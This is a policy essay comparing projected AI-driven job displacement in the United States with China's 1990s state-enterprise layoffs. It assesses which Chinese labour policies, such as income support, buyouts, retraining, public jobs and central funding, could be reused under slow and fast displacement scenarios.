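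The American labour market is also more used to layoffs than Chinese state enterprises were. US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, about 1 per cent of payrolls, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that pace they lay off about 19 million people a year, and Briggs's figure of 1.5 million a year would add 8 per cent. Most of the 19 million find work through existing channels, whereas China had to create labour exchanges, unemployment insurance and a private job market during the layoffs.

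The slower forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. Goldman Sachs assumed a 15 per cent productivity gain in August 2025 and kept that figure in October 2026, although AI models had improved a great deal in between. If the gain were 30 per cent, the same method would put displacement at 18 per cent of workers, or 1.8 per cent a year, about two-thirds of the Chinese rate. Goldman Sachs also assumes that AI will displace as many workers per point of productivity as earlier technologies did. Amodei disputes this because he regards AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that could do most kinds of work.

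So far, AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on jobs. Neil Thompson, who studies automation at MIT, explained on the same podcast that a firm can automate a task only if the AI can do it, can get all the information it needs and costs less than the worker. Lack of access to private records or the price of a very reliable system can delay adoption for years. Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, gave a similar reason in July 2026. He found no occupation in which the company's model Claude handled every task, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But he accepted that the outlook would change if AI began to automate innovation.

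Most economists also expect a slow effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 69 economists gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms people at many tasks and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people can. Even in that scenario, they expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 per cent in 2025 to 59.1 per cent in 2030, and attributed only about half of the decline to AI. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before the models released later in 2026, so some might now think the rapid scenario more likely.

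### Jobs to move into

Urban employment in China grew throughout the layoffs. The table is calculated from the figures that Brooks and Tao collected.

| Urban employer | 1995 (million) | 2001 (million) | Change (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State units | 112.6 | 76.4 | −36.2 |
| Collectives | 31.5 | 12.9 | −18.6 |
| Jointly owned firms | 3.7 | 15.2 | +11.5 |
| Private and foreign firms | 25.7 | 43.3 | +17.6 |
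| Not recorded by type of employer | 16.9 | 91.6 | +74.7 |
| All urban jobs | 190.4 | 239.4 | +49.0 |

Some of the jobs in jointly owned firms were old state jobs under a new label. The largest increase, in the last category, is unexplained, but Brooks and Tao attribute it mostly to informal work such as street trade, construction and household services, which official statistics cover badly. Rural migrants took many of these jobs, but laid-off workers took some too. When Shanghai's statistical bureau surveyed 3,000 laid-off workers in February 1998, 971 were earning money, according to Gu. Most of those in unregistered work had service jobs that needed almost no specific skills, and on average they earned only 6.3 per cent less than before.

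There was still work for street traders and builders because the layoffs came from the way the state ran its enterprises, which did not make that work less useful. State shops and restaurants also laid people off, but their customers still wanted food and clothes, which private traders could sell them.

AI could affect both the jobs people lose and the jobs they would move to. Ramírez and colleagues expect the largest declines in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics. Selling and driving were among the main jobs that laid-off workers in Wuhan turned to, and driverless taxis now operate in the city. They expect growth in health care, construction and management. A laid-off Chinese worker could start selling socks on the street the next morning, but about 85 per cent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and only one worker in seven could move into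 one with little or no retraining.

Many economists reply that technology creates work as well as destroying it. Briggs attributes about 85 per cent of American job growth over the past 80 years to new kinds of job created by technology. American employers create around 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million. Creating 5 per cent more would add 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade, which is the number he expects AI to displace. Ramírez and colleagues use a different method and reach a similar balance. They estimate that automation removes work equivalent to 36 million jobs and growth adds more than 40 million.

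Acemoglu objects that no law of economics makes job creation match job destruction. New jobs kept pace easily in the 1950s and 1960s, but since about 1980 the American economy has created too few good jobs for people without degrees. Their wages stagnated, and many men stopped working. He thinks AI could do the same to office workers. His objection is stronger for planning support, because Briggs's argument is about the long run and Briggs is unsure whether new jobs will come fast enough.

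Displaced workers are most likely to find new jobs in human services. In Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, which discusses the same survey of economists, care and service jobs grow as a share of the workforce in every scenario. But pay could fall even where jobs are plentiful. Thompson gives the example of taxi driving, where satellite navigation took over the hardest part of the job, knowing the streets, so many more people could drive and wages fell. If AI makes a care or repair job easier to learn, displaced workers could enter it more easily but would also face more competition.

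Most of the work that laid-off Chinese workers found was physical, such as cooking, cleaning, carrying and building, which AI cannot do without robots. Acemoglu estimates that physical tasks make up about half of the work in the American economy and calls the combination of AI and robotics the biggest wildcard. As long as robots remain expensive or clumsy, displaced office workers can move into physical jobs, though often for less pay. If robots become cheap and capable, they could do those jobs too, and the main reason for comparing AI job loss with China's layoffs would no longer hold.

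Estonia's experience also suggests that the availability of new jobs matters more than the speed of job cuts. By Lehmann's figures, Estonian employers shed workers in the early 1990s at more than four times the Chinese rate, yet most of those workers found new jobs within six months because new firms were hiring quickly. But Estonia is a small country, and its workers, like others in the Soviet Union, had a labour system that Gu considers closer to a market than China's. Its success therefore does not show that China could have moved faster, especially in the north-east, where few firms were hiring.

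### Control over the timing

The Chinese state owned the enterprises that cut jobs, so it could plan the cuts. Ministries set targets for each industry, Shanghai admitted workers to its re-employment service centres in stages, and the central government ordered other cities to open centres when the layoffs grew. But the state's control was limited. According to the OECD paper on state enterprises, leaders first went slowly for fear of unrest, then sped up because loss-making enterprises had become too expensive. The Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 then slowed the economy, so many workers lost their jobs when new ones were hard to find.

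With AI, thousands of private firms would decide separately when to cut jobs, and they are likely to make many of their cuts in the same downturns. Briggs found that firms replacing workers with earlier technologies mostly waited for a downturn. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady while the economy grew, but it fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. Across 25 occupations that technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 per cent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

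This finding weakens Briggs's reassurance about unemployment, which depends on the job losses being well spread over ten years. If half of his 15 million workers lost their jobs in a two-year recession, the rate would be about 2.25 per cent of the workforce a year, not far below China's. They would also be competing for jobs with everyone the recession itself had put out of work. Goldman Sachs does not forecast a recession in 2027 and expects AI to displace more workers in later years.

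Because employers would decide separately, the losses could also come gradually. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, expects a series of changes over years or decades, starting at different times in different occupations. Some of these changes would be fast for the people involved. Managers may also delay cuts for reasons unrelated to profit. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes in his November article, lists several, including wanting people to boss around and not wanting to feel guilty about dismissals. Chinese managers were also reluctant to dismiss workers until the state gave them quotas.

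A slowdown in hiring is even harder to control. Irwin and Brown suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that AI's effect on the American labour market may be appearing as slower hiring instead of rising unemployment. Chinese enterprises had to list workers before laying them off, so officials could delay the list, subsidise the layoffs or send the workers to a re-employment centre. Governments can still slow particular uses of AI, as Chinese officials did when they held back approvals for driverless taxis, but a firm that stops recruiting makes no list, so they have no comparable way to postpone the loss of jobs that are never advertised.

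Governments have sometimes slowed job loss without controlling every employer. According to Gu, high unemployment appeared early in almost every post-communist country in Europe except Czechoslovakia, which partly avoided it through measures such as work-sharing, where employers shorten staff hours to keep more workers.

### The people and places affected

Most laid-off workers in China were over 35 and had left school early, whereas the clearest losses in the United States so far are among people in their early twenties, many of them graduates. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations whose work AI is better able to do, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing their jobs faster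 than others.

McCrory, by contrast, found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs people use Claude to automate the most than among other workers. Both results can be right, because Kaymak's measure is based on what AI could do, not on how people use it. But if AI were causing the rise that Kaymak found, the rise should be clearest where people use AI most. McCrory's result is therefore a reason for caution about attributing that rise to AI, though it covers only one company's model and he also reports weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

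These young Americans are more like the Chinese who reached working age as state enterprises stopped hiring than like laid-off steelworkers. At about 30, women born in the 1970s had an unemployment rate of roughly 10 per cent, against 3 per cent for women born in the 1960s, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Understate Chinese Unemployment Rate* (2015). So a halt in hiring can do lasting harm even to people who never lose a job. The parallel fails on education, because Chinese graduates were much less likely to be unemployed than other young people, whereas AI may reduce the value of the skills that a degree provides.

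Young graduates may still recover more easily than China's laid-off workers did. Goldman Sachs economists found in 40 years of data on workers displaced by technology that the damage could last for years, but that recent graduates may be the best equipped to cope (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). They have decades to retrain and fewer family commitments. But that history may be a poor guide if AI removes the junior jobs in which graduates used to learn.

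The people who lose jobs to AI in ten years may be more like China's laid-off workers than those affected now. Ramírez and colleagues find that more than 70 per cent of declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of jobs. Acemoglu thinks the most exposed workers are the eight or nine million Americans in customer service and back-office jobs. Many of them could be middle-aged, with long experience of one routine job and few formal qualifications. Chinese employers were least willing to hire such workers.

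Where the losses fall also matters. China's north-east lost 42 per cent of its state jobs in seven years. The United States had a milder case in what economists call the "China shock", when cheap imports closed many factories after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘The gains will be substantial’*, reports that Chinese competition caused 59.3 per cent of the manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019, and gives a figure of about four million jobs. Over 18 years that is roughly 220,000 a year, or about 0.15 per cent of the workforce, compared with 2.8 per cent in China. National unemployment remained low, but the losses were concentrated in particular industries and the towns that depended on them.

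Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo thinks AI will follow the same course as the China shock, and he finds this encouraging because cheap Chinese parts made the remaining American manufacturers more productive. Their output, after inflation, was 50 per cent higher in 2024 than in 2001. David Autor, one of the three economists who named the China shock, disagrees with the comparison. He expects AI to replace particular functions within jobs throughout the economy, so job losses will not be concentrated in particular regions in the same way. He also points out that Chinese imports simply took business away from American firms, while many firms will experience AI as a gain in productivity.

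Autor's distinction is more useful here because it also separates AI from the state layoffs. Scattered losses would spare most places what happened in Liaoyang, where nearly every large employer failed at once and laid-off workers had few customers for their stalls. Scattered workers would probably also find it harder to organise, since China's largest protests came from whole factories whose workers could blame the same employer or city government. They could get less help than workers at a closed steelworks, even if there were more of them.

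### Paying for support

China paid for the layoffs during a long period of fast growth, which averaged about 10 per cent a year over several decades, according to IZA World of Labor's *The Chinese labor market, 2000–2016*. It had little other money to draw on, since the state enterprises and the banks that lent to them were in trouble. Today China is far richer, but it grows more slowly, its local governments are short of money and its workforce is ageing rapidly.

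Ageing will raise spending on pensions and health care, leaving less for displaced workers, but it will also reduce the number of people looking for work. In the 1990s China's labour force was growing by about 1.5 per cent a year, and by Brooks and Tao's estimate the countryside still had about 150 million surplus workers, many of whom wanted jobs in the cities. Workers laid off today would face less of this competition. Ramírez and colleagues expect the United States to have more jobs in 2035 than now but fewer workers to fill them, because so many people will retire.

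Growth may create fewer jobs than it once did. Brooks and Tao calculated that a 1 per cent rise in China's output usually raised employment by about 0.5 per cent. In the late 1990s, while state enterprises were cutting staff to raise productivity, the figure fell to about 0.2 per cent. Growth driven by AI could also create fewer jobs, since it too would come partly from producing more with fewer people.

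Rich countries start with unemployment insurance and public pensions already in place. China now has these too, but in 2025 its unemployment insurance covered only 249 million of about 475 million urban workers, or 52 per cent, according to *China's unemployment rate is 5%*, an article from the Shanghai business school CEIBS. Insurance also does little for someone who has never had a job, so it would miss many of the young people who now seem most affected by AI.

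The strongest reason to expect governments to cope is that AI should make economies richer. Most of China's layoffs came from money-losing enterprises, and the weakest factories paid the smallest buyouts. But a firm that cuts staff because AI does the work more cheaply should become more profitable, so it could pay severance or higher taxes.

In the rapid scenario, the economists expect American output to grow by 3.5 per cent a year instead of 2.5 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that output in 2050 would then be $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. The economists also expect AI to eliminate about 10 million jobs in that scenario. The extra $11 trillion a year would be $1.1 million for each lost job, so a tax that raised a twentieth of it would provide $55,000 a year per job.

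Collecting that money would be harder. The economists expect the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, so a tax would have to reach profits and wealth, which are easier to move abroad than wages. Amodei has called for progressive taxes, possibly aimed at the profits of AI companies. When he did so in January 2026, most of those companies were losing a lot of money, and his own expected to break even only by the end of 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Nearly 46 per cent of the surveyed economists opposed a tax on the computing power that AI uses. The gains from AI may also go to firms in other industries or to consumers through lower prices, and people could lose their jobs years before a government could tax any of those gains.

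## Which of the policies could be used again

Governments could use most of China's policies again, but usually with changes. The safest to copy are central funding, and pensions and health cover that do not depend on the employer. The worst to copy is leaving displaced workers to find informal work without insurance.

The verdict on each policy depends on whether other jobs are growing. In the slow case below, AI displaces people gradually while employers elsewhere hire. In the fast case, many people lose their jobs within a few years and too few new jobs appear. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, draw a similar contrast for the United States. If new jobs emerge, they assume that the unemployment rate rises by 1 percentage point and the share of people in the labour force falls by 1 point. If displacement is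 permanent, they assume that unemployment rises by 2 points and the share in the labour force falls by 4. Job losses build up at a moderate pace in both of their scenarios, so the fast case here is harsher than either.

| Policy | Slow case | Fast case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited income support | Enough for most people | Needs a longer limit | Usable if changed |
| Pensions and health cover separate from the employer | Makes changing jobs easier | Keeps people insured | Usable |
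| Buyouts | Help if someone else pays contributions | Money runs out | Usable if changed |
| Early retirement | Only close to pension age | Frees some jobs | Usable if changed |
| Retraining | Helps where employers are hiring | Does little alone | Usable if changed |
| Public jobs | Small programme | Large programme | Usable if changed |
| Help to start firms | Helps a minority | Too few customers | Usable on a small scale |
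| Reliance on informal work | Poor jobs | Poor jobs, and too few | Not usable |
| Central funding | Works | Essential | Usable |
| Local funding | Weakest where losses are worst | Fails | Not usable |
| Slowing layoffs | Little need | Buys time | Usable if changed |

### Income support from a third party

China's re-employment service centres worked best where the enterprise could pay its share of the cost and the city was creating jobs, but they never reached many laid-off workers.

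The United States had a similar problem with Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered longer benefits and free training to people who lost their jobs to imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how few people it reached. Officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years after Congress created the programme in 1962. They approved 81 per cent in 1980, but under 15 per cent in the next two years, after the Reagan administration became stricter. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early and mid-2000s, yet the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006. Congress let it lapse in 2022.

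Unkept promises also did political damage. The political scientist Yotam Margalit, whom Leibenluft cites, found that when jobs were lost to foreign competition, the governing party lost more votes in places where officials had refused a larger share of applicants for aid.

Much of the trouble came from making workers show that they had lost their jobs to imports. Showing that they had lost them to AI would be harder, because employers often have several reasons for a cut and may misreport them. Leibenluft therefore argues that most help should go to all displaced workers, whatever the cause. Marinescu, in *Resilient by Design*, proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" with longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance, but only for workers displaced by AI, so officials would need to test the cause. For wage insurance, Dynan and colleagues suggest a compromise that would also work here, in which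 officials look for signs of a lasting change, such as a mass layoff, a shrinking occupation or a large fall in pay.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that trade unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Some Chinese enterprises hid layoffs, which a union would have no reason to do. But fewer than 6 per cent of American private-sector workers belong to a union, and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised, according to Brookings' survey of policy ideas, *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). Unions would have to build offices for occupations in which they have hardly any members.

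According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, American unemployment insurance generally requires about 12 months of sufficient earnings, so it excludes graduates who have never had a job. The AI company Anthropic (2026) suggests monthly payments for new entrants who have searched for some time without success, once unemployment reaches about 10 per cent. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in showing that governments can manage its effects, but its proposal would cover a group that the Chinese centres also left out.

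The main objection to income support is that it delays people's return to work. Giles found that Chinese men with access to benefits were 34 per cent less likely to find work within a year, though the true effect may be smaller. Dynan and colleagues cite research showing that unemployed people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. But Anthropic cites studies of the Great Recession and the pandemic in which paying benefits for longer did little to discourage job search.

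These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how many jobs there are. When employers are struggling to fill posts, someone who searches less leaves a post empty for longer, but when jobs are scarce, another applicant takes the post and total employment hardly changes. The objection is therefore a good reason for a time limit in the slow case but a poor reason to cut people off in the fast case. Support of this kind could be used again if a national fund pays for it, new entrants can claim it, and the time limit lengthens automatically when hiring is weak.

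### What three years of support would cost

Suppose one million people lose jobs that paid $45,000 a year, and a national fund pays each of them half of the old wage, or $22,500 a year, for up to three years. At the end of each year, 40 per cent of those still on support leave it, mostly for new jobs. The total cost is

cost = people × yearly payment × (1 + s + s²)

where s is the share who stay on from one year to the next, here 0.6. The table compares this with a second group, in which only 20 per cent leave each year.

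| | 40% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| People supported in year 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People supported in year 2 | 600,000 | 800,000 |
| People supported in year 3 | 360,000 | 640,000 |
| Total cost | $44.1 billion | $54.9 billion |
| Still without work when support ends | 216,000 | 512,000 |

Halving the rate at which people find work raises the cost by only a quarter, but it more than doubles the number who have no work when the money stops. The budget alone would therefore not show most of the damage. Without a time limit, people would draw support for an average of 2.5 years in the first group and five years in the second, and the cost would be about $56 billion for the first and $113 billion for the second.

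The same calculation gives an idea of the possible effect of a delay in returning to work. Suppose 40 per cent would leave each year if benefits had no effect on job search, and benefits reduced this by the full 34 per cent that Giles estimated, to about 26 per cent. The fund would then pay about $51 billion, a sixth more, and almost 400,000 people would still be without work after three years, instead of 216,000. If jobs were available, that lost work would matter more than the extra $7 billion.

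A payment as low as China's, about 15 per cent of the average wage, would cut the fund's spending to $13 billion. Every $1,000 a year that the fund paid towards each person's health or pension cover would add about $2 billion to its spending.

If a million people lost their jobs every year, the fund would support three groups at once, one in each year of support. Its yearly spending would equal the full three-year cost of one group. On Briggs's forecast of 1.5 million displaced Americans a year, the fund would spend about $66 billion a year. At the Chinese rate of 2.8 per cent of the workforce, about 4.5 million people would join each year, and if exits from the fund were halved, it would spend about $250 billion a year. Many office workers earn well over $45,000, so the fund would also need to cap payments to stay within these figures.

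### Pensions and health cover that stay with the worker

Many Chinese workers stayed in jobs that existed only in name because their pensions and health cover came through the enterprise. Early retirement worked better than the other ways of leaving, largely because the pension fund paid for it.

Americans face a similar problem with health insurance. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme, ahead of job-market conditions or the government's ability to run one. People who lose a job can keep their old plan if they also pay the employer's share, or they can buy a private plan. Both are expensive for someone without a wage.

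*Business Plan for America*, by the American business group Leadership Now, recommends "portable benefits", meaning health insurance, retirement savings and other benefits that people keep when they change jobs. These help someone who moves straight from one employer to another, but do much less for someone who is out of work for two years, because nobody is paying into the account. Many bought-out workers in north-east China stopped contributing to their pensions or never started. For portable benefits to work, the state would therefore need to pay basic contributions during unemployment. Dynan and colleagues point out that the American public pension would need a similar change, because people who spend years without work earn fewer credits and retire on less.

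Public health insurance could be expensive for taxpayers, especially if employers dropped their own plans in response. But in the fast case, many people would lose their employer's plan anyway, and Dynan and colleagues expect this to increase pressure for wider public insurance. The government would then mostly be choosing between paying for cover before people fall ill and paying afterwards.

Health insurance that doesn't depend on a person's employer could be used again whether or not other jobs are growing. If they are, people can move to a small firm or work for themselves without losing their insurance. If they are not, displaced workers can at least still see a doctor, which many laid-off Chinese workers could not afford to do. Countries with national health insurance have already done much of this.

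### Buyouts and wage insurance

Buyouts in China were tolerable for people who worked for a rich employer and were close to a pension. They were much worse for others, because the payout depended on the employer's finances and workers had to pay for their own insurance out of it.

Most countries still require some form of severance pay. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, describes it as insurance that pays a fixed sum, whatever the worker goes on to lose. Someone who finds an equally good job the next week gets as much as someone who never works again. Insuring the actual loss instead is rare, but Parsons thinks people may exaggerate the difficulties.

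The American trade programme included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. It paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one for up to two years. A worker whose pay fell from $45,000 to $36,000 a year would receive $4,500 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance, at 50, with people just too young. The two groups were otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference at that age is good evidence that the insurance caused it. The researchers' summary for the New York Fed, *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), covers 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Those who qualified were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years, but the difference disappeared after four. They earned over $18,000 more over four years, not counting the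 subsidy, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The government recovered the whole cost through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

The $18,000 equalled 10 per cent of the workers' old pay over four years, which implies that they had earned about $45,000 a year, the wage used in the budget above. It was also a 26 per cent increase over the earnings of people who were too young for the insurance, who must therefore have earned only about $69,000 in four years, compared with the $180,000 their old jobs would have paid. Even this very successful scheme made up only a small part of the loss.

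A national scheme might work less well. Employers could offer lower wages if they knew that the state would make up part of the difference. They were unlikely to do this when few applicants had the insurance. Anthropic notes that results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Dynan and colleagues also question the scheme's fairness, since two people doing the same job for the same wage would receive different amounts because one used to earn more.

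None of these objections rules out wage insurance in the slow case, where it gives people a reason to take a new job quickly. It is nearly useless in the fast case because it pays only people who find work. Buyouts pay people whether or not they find work, but a single payment runs out. They are usable if the law sets a minimum for each year of service, a public fund pays when the employer cannot, and someone other than the worker covers pension and health contributions.

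### Early retirement

Early retirement gave older Chinese workers a secure income, but it led many of them to stop working permanently. In the United States it would reverse decades of policy. Congress has raised the age for a full public pension from 65 to 67, and Dynan and colleagues discuss lowering that age only for the scenario in which jobs disappear permanently. They note that the pension system was created in the 1930s partly to persuade older workers to leave jobs that younger people needed.

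Early retirement helps displaced workers find jobs only if they can do the jobs that retirees leave. A 24-year-old programmer cannot take over from a 63-year-old nurse. Retirees may also keep working, as many did in China. A pension with no limit on earnings protects retirees well but frees fewer jobs.

In the slow case, early retirement is a bad choice for most ages, because ageing countries will be short of workers and a person who retires at 55 may draw a pension for thirty years. It makes more sense for someone only a few years from pension age, who would have little time to benefit from retraining. In the fast case, the lost labour matters less. German researchers cited by Dynan and colleagues found that people who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with life when they retired, while people retiring from a job reported little change. Being called retired instead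 of unemployed seems to remove some of the shame, even if nothing else changes.

Early retirement could be used again if a national pension fund paid for it and governments limited it to people within about five years of pension age, as China did with internal retirement. Governments could widen the age range if hiring stayed weak for several years.

### Retraining

Retraining helped people find work in Wuhan, where services were growing, but had no effect or a harmful one in Shenyang. American evidence is also mixed. A 2012 evaluation for the US labour department found that people in the trade programme had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers after four years, but had lost so much income while training that the programme cost society $53,802 more per participant than it produced in benefits.

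In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that earlier safety nets did little for people changing jobs, raised costs for everyone else and could leave millions idle if governments expanded them. They are probably thinking of results like the 2012 figure. It supports them, but the evaluation covered only four years, including a deep recession, and the people who joined the programme may have differed from those who did not.

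The economist Benjamin Hyman avoided the second problem by comparing government investigators. Some approved many more applications than others from the same industries, so whether a worker got help depended partly on which investigator read the file. His study is the better evidence because chance played a large part in who got help. It also followed workers for much longer. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in pay while training and then earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded with time, but only in states where training was short. Hyman suspects they faded because technology kept changing which skills employers wanted.

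AI may make that problem worse. Dynan and colleagues favour short courses that people can repeat later, but these are hard to combine with longer training, which Hyman's results suggest has more lasting benefits. Courses that employers in a growing industry help to plan have the best record.

As a share of GDP, public spending on training and job services in the United States is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies. Many current proposals would raise it. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a "right to retraining", and Chinese economists have proposed skills accounts. But a training course cannot help much if the occupation requires a licence that takes years to get. About 24 per cent of American workers hold a licence or certificate, so Anthropic's proposal to pay states that shorten the time needed to get one could matter as much as the training.

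Retraining also doesn't help graduates who need experience more than another course. Dynan and colleagues suggest that junior jobs are partly training, and that employers offer too few of them because trained people often leave for other firms. If AI takes over the simple tasks that used to make beginners worth their wages, subsidizing junior jobs might work better than retraining.

Governments can use retraining again if they pay for courses only where employers are hiring and give trainees an income while they study. If AI eliminates jobs quickly, retraining would mostly change who gets the few jobs available.

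### Public jobs

China's public jobs for older workers lasted only as long as local governments could pay for them.

Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with a larger AmeriCorps, the federal programme of paid community service. Two much bigger federal programmes in the 1930s each employed about three million people, when the American labour force was about 50 million. Dynan and colleagues doubt that public works could employ so many people again because construction now needs skilled workers and expensive machines. They think care for children and older people would suit a large programme better, since some of the work needs little training or equipment and many families cannot afford care.

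Public jobs are usually criticised for replacing private ones or producing nothing useful. Care jobs answer that objection well where families would otherwise go without care, but less well where the state would be competing with private carers. Cost is a smaller problem than it seems. A public job paying $30,000 would cost $7,500 a year more than the benefit in the budget example, before supervision costs, and the public would get a year's work in return. In a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots and AI did nearly all paid work, 39 per cent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 per cent a monthly payment to every adult.

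Public jobs could be used again if the central government funds them for several years at a time and opens them to young people as well as old. In the slow case, a small programme for people near retirement would be enough, since a large one could keep people from taking better jobs. In the fast case, public jobs may be the only policy here that directly creates work for displaced people.

### New firms and informal work

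At most a few per cent of laid-off Chinese workers started companies, and many more ran street stalls because nobody would hire them. The tax relief and small loans of 2002 suited the stallholders better than the earlier tax breaks.

The nearest present-day idea is to help people work for themselves. An undated Brookings paper argues that programmes should go beyond "reskilling" and spend more on moving people from traditional jobs to other kinds of paid work. AI may help, since one person can now do design, accounts and programming that once needed several. But it helps competitors just as much, and the new businesses in Daqing failed because they lacked customers rather than skill. In the slow case, help with starting a firm could work for a minority. In the fast case, many people would be trying to sell services while their neighbours were cutting back on spending.

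The best argument for relying on informal work is that it absorbed millions of laid-off Chinese workers quickly and cost the government almost nothing. Some Chinese economists in Farquharson's survey see flexible work as a safety net until new jobs appear, while others warn that people will slide into worse-paid and less productive work. The growing number of gig workers also makes wider social security more urgent and more expensive, so the government saves less than it seems to. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth explains that unemployment insurance in the United States excludes most independent contractors because traditional employers pay the payroll taxes that fund it.

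Governments should insure people who do informal work. They should not rely on such work, even in the slow case, but banning it would be worse, since people without benefits need some way to earn money.

### Who should pay

In China, the places with the most layoffs had the least money to deal with them, so the central government ended up covering much of the cost.

American unemployment insurance still depends heavily on the states, which set the length and level of benefits within federal rules. Many run old computer systems that could not handle the number of claims during the pandemic. Some took months to introduce emergency extensions, and the programme made billions of dollars in improper payments. Federal law lengthens benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but Anthropic notes that the rule can take effect late and unevenly. The federal government can borrow, but states have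 to keep their operating budgets close to balance, so a recession that raises claims reduces the money they have for other help.

The best argument for local funding is that a city spending its own money has a reason to check claims and find people work. In China, some places inflated their layoff figures to get larger subsidies. A central fund can prevent most of this by paying individuals based on tax and wage records instead of relying on layoff counts from employers or cities. Local offices could still choose the courses and public jobs. In both cases, central funding is usable as the main source of money and local funding is not.

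Central money is only useful if it is reliable. During the 1980s, American states had to apply every year for funds to administer the trade programme, so they could not build up a permanent staff.

### Slowing the layoffs

Shanghai spread its layoffs over time because the state owned the employers and private firms were growing. Elsewhere, enterprises used rotating layoffs to avoid ever cutting their workforce. A government that does not own the employers can make dismissal slower or more expensive, or pay firms to keep people.

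Notice rules are the mildest option. New York was the first state to make employers disclose when automation causes a mass layoff, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*. Three states now have such a rule, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). California's governor signed its version on 30 September 2026. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* explains that the law adds AI to the reasons employers must disclose but leaves the 60 days' notice, the size of layoff covered and the penalties unchanged. China's "buffer period" goes further than these rules, but only on paper.

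Disclosure could still give governments better figures on layoffs if employers answer honestly. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six federal bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, which mostly deal with measurement and training. It questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. Employers can name whichever cause suits them, so recording how many people a firm hires and dismisses in each occupation would be more useful than asking for a reason.

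Short-time work does more to keep people in their jobs. Employers reduce everyone's hours instead of dismissing some staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Research that Anthropic cites suggests such subsidies preserve jobs during a shock but can prop up unproductive firms. The subsidies suit a temporary fall in sales. If AI has taken over the work for good, they only postpone dismissals, much as rotating layoffs did. Anthropic also proposes tax credits for firms that move staff to substantially different work, which avoids this problem but gives firms a reason to change job titles without changing the work.

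Other proposals would make automation more expensive or forbid some of it. Illinois has banned AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals, and New York legislators have proposed taxing, or withholding subsidies from, companies that replace workers. Congressman Greg Casar wants a tax on AI providers, with higher rates for use by large corporations. He argues that employers now save payroll tax whenever they replace a person with AI, and that a tax on AI use would raise money even if the providers were still unprofitable. The Sling, an economics site, published an argument for higher taxes on the profits of industries that cause large job losses, on the principle that firms should pay for the harm they cause, as polluters should.

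Unlike any rule about layoffs, a tax on AI use also affects firms that simply stop hiring. But it would raise the cost of AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them, and it would slow the productivity growth that could pay for support for workers. Dynan and colleagues discuss the opposite approach, abolishing payroll taxes, which would cut the cost of employing someone by roughly 15 per cent. That would favour workers without penalising any technology, but the government would have to find other money for pensions.

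The value of slowing displacement depends on what happens during the delay. If AI displaces workers slowly, retirement and ordinary job changes already absorb most of the losses, so a tax or ban would give up useful output for little gain. If it displaces them quickly, a delay might be worth more, because it would give governments time to build a payment system and spread the competition for jobs over more years. Anthropic says it would then support rules to manage the pace of displacement, starting at around 10 per cent unemployment, provided they applied to every firm. A company that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Slowing displacement is a usable policy if it is temporary, covers all employers and comes with help for the workers it protects.

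### Cash for everyone

China's nearest equivalent to a general cash payment was dibao, which missed most poor households and often left people no better off when they found work. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid both problems, because people would not have to apply and would keep the money if they earned more.

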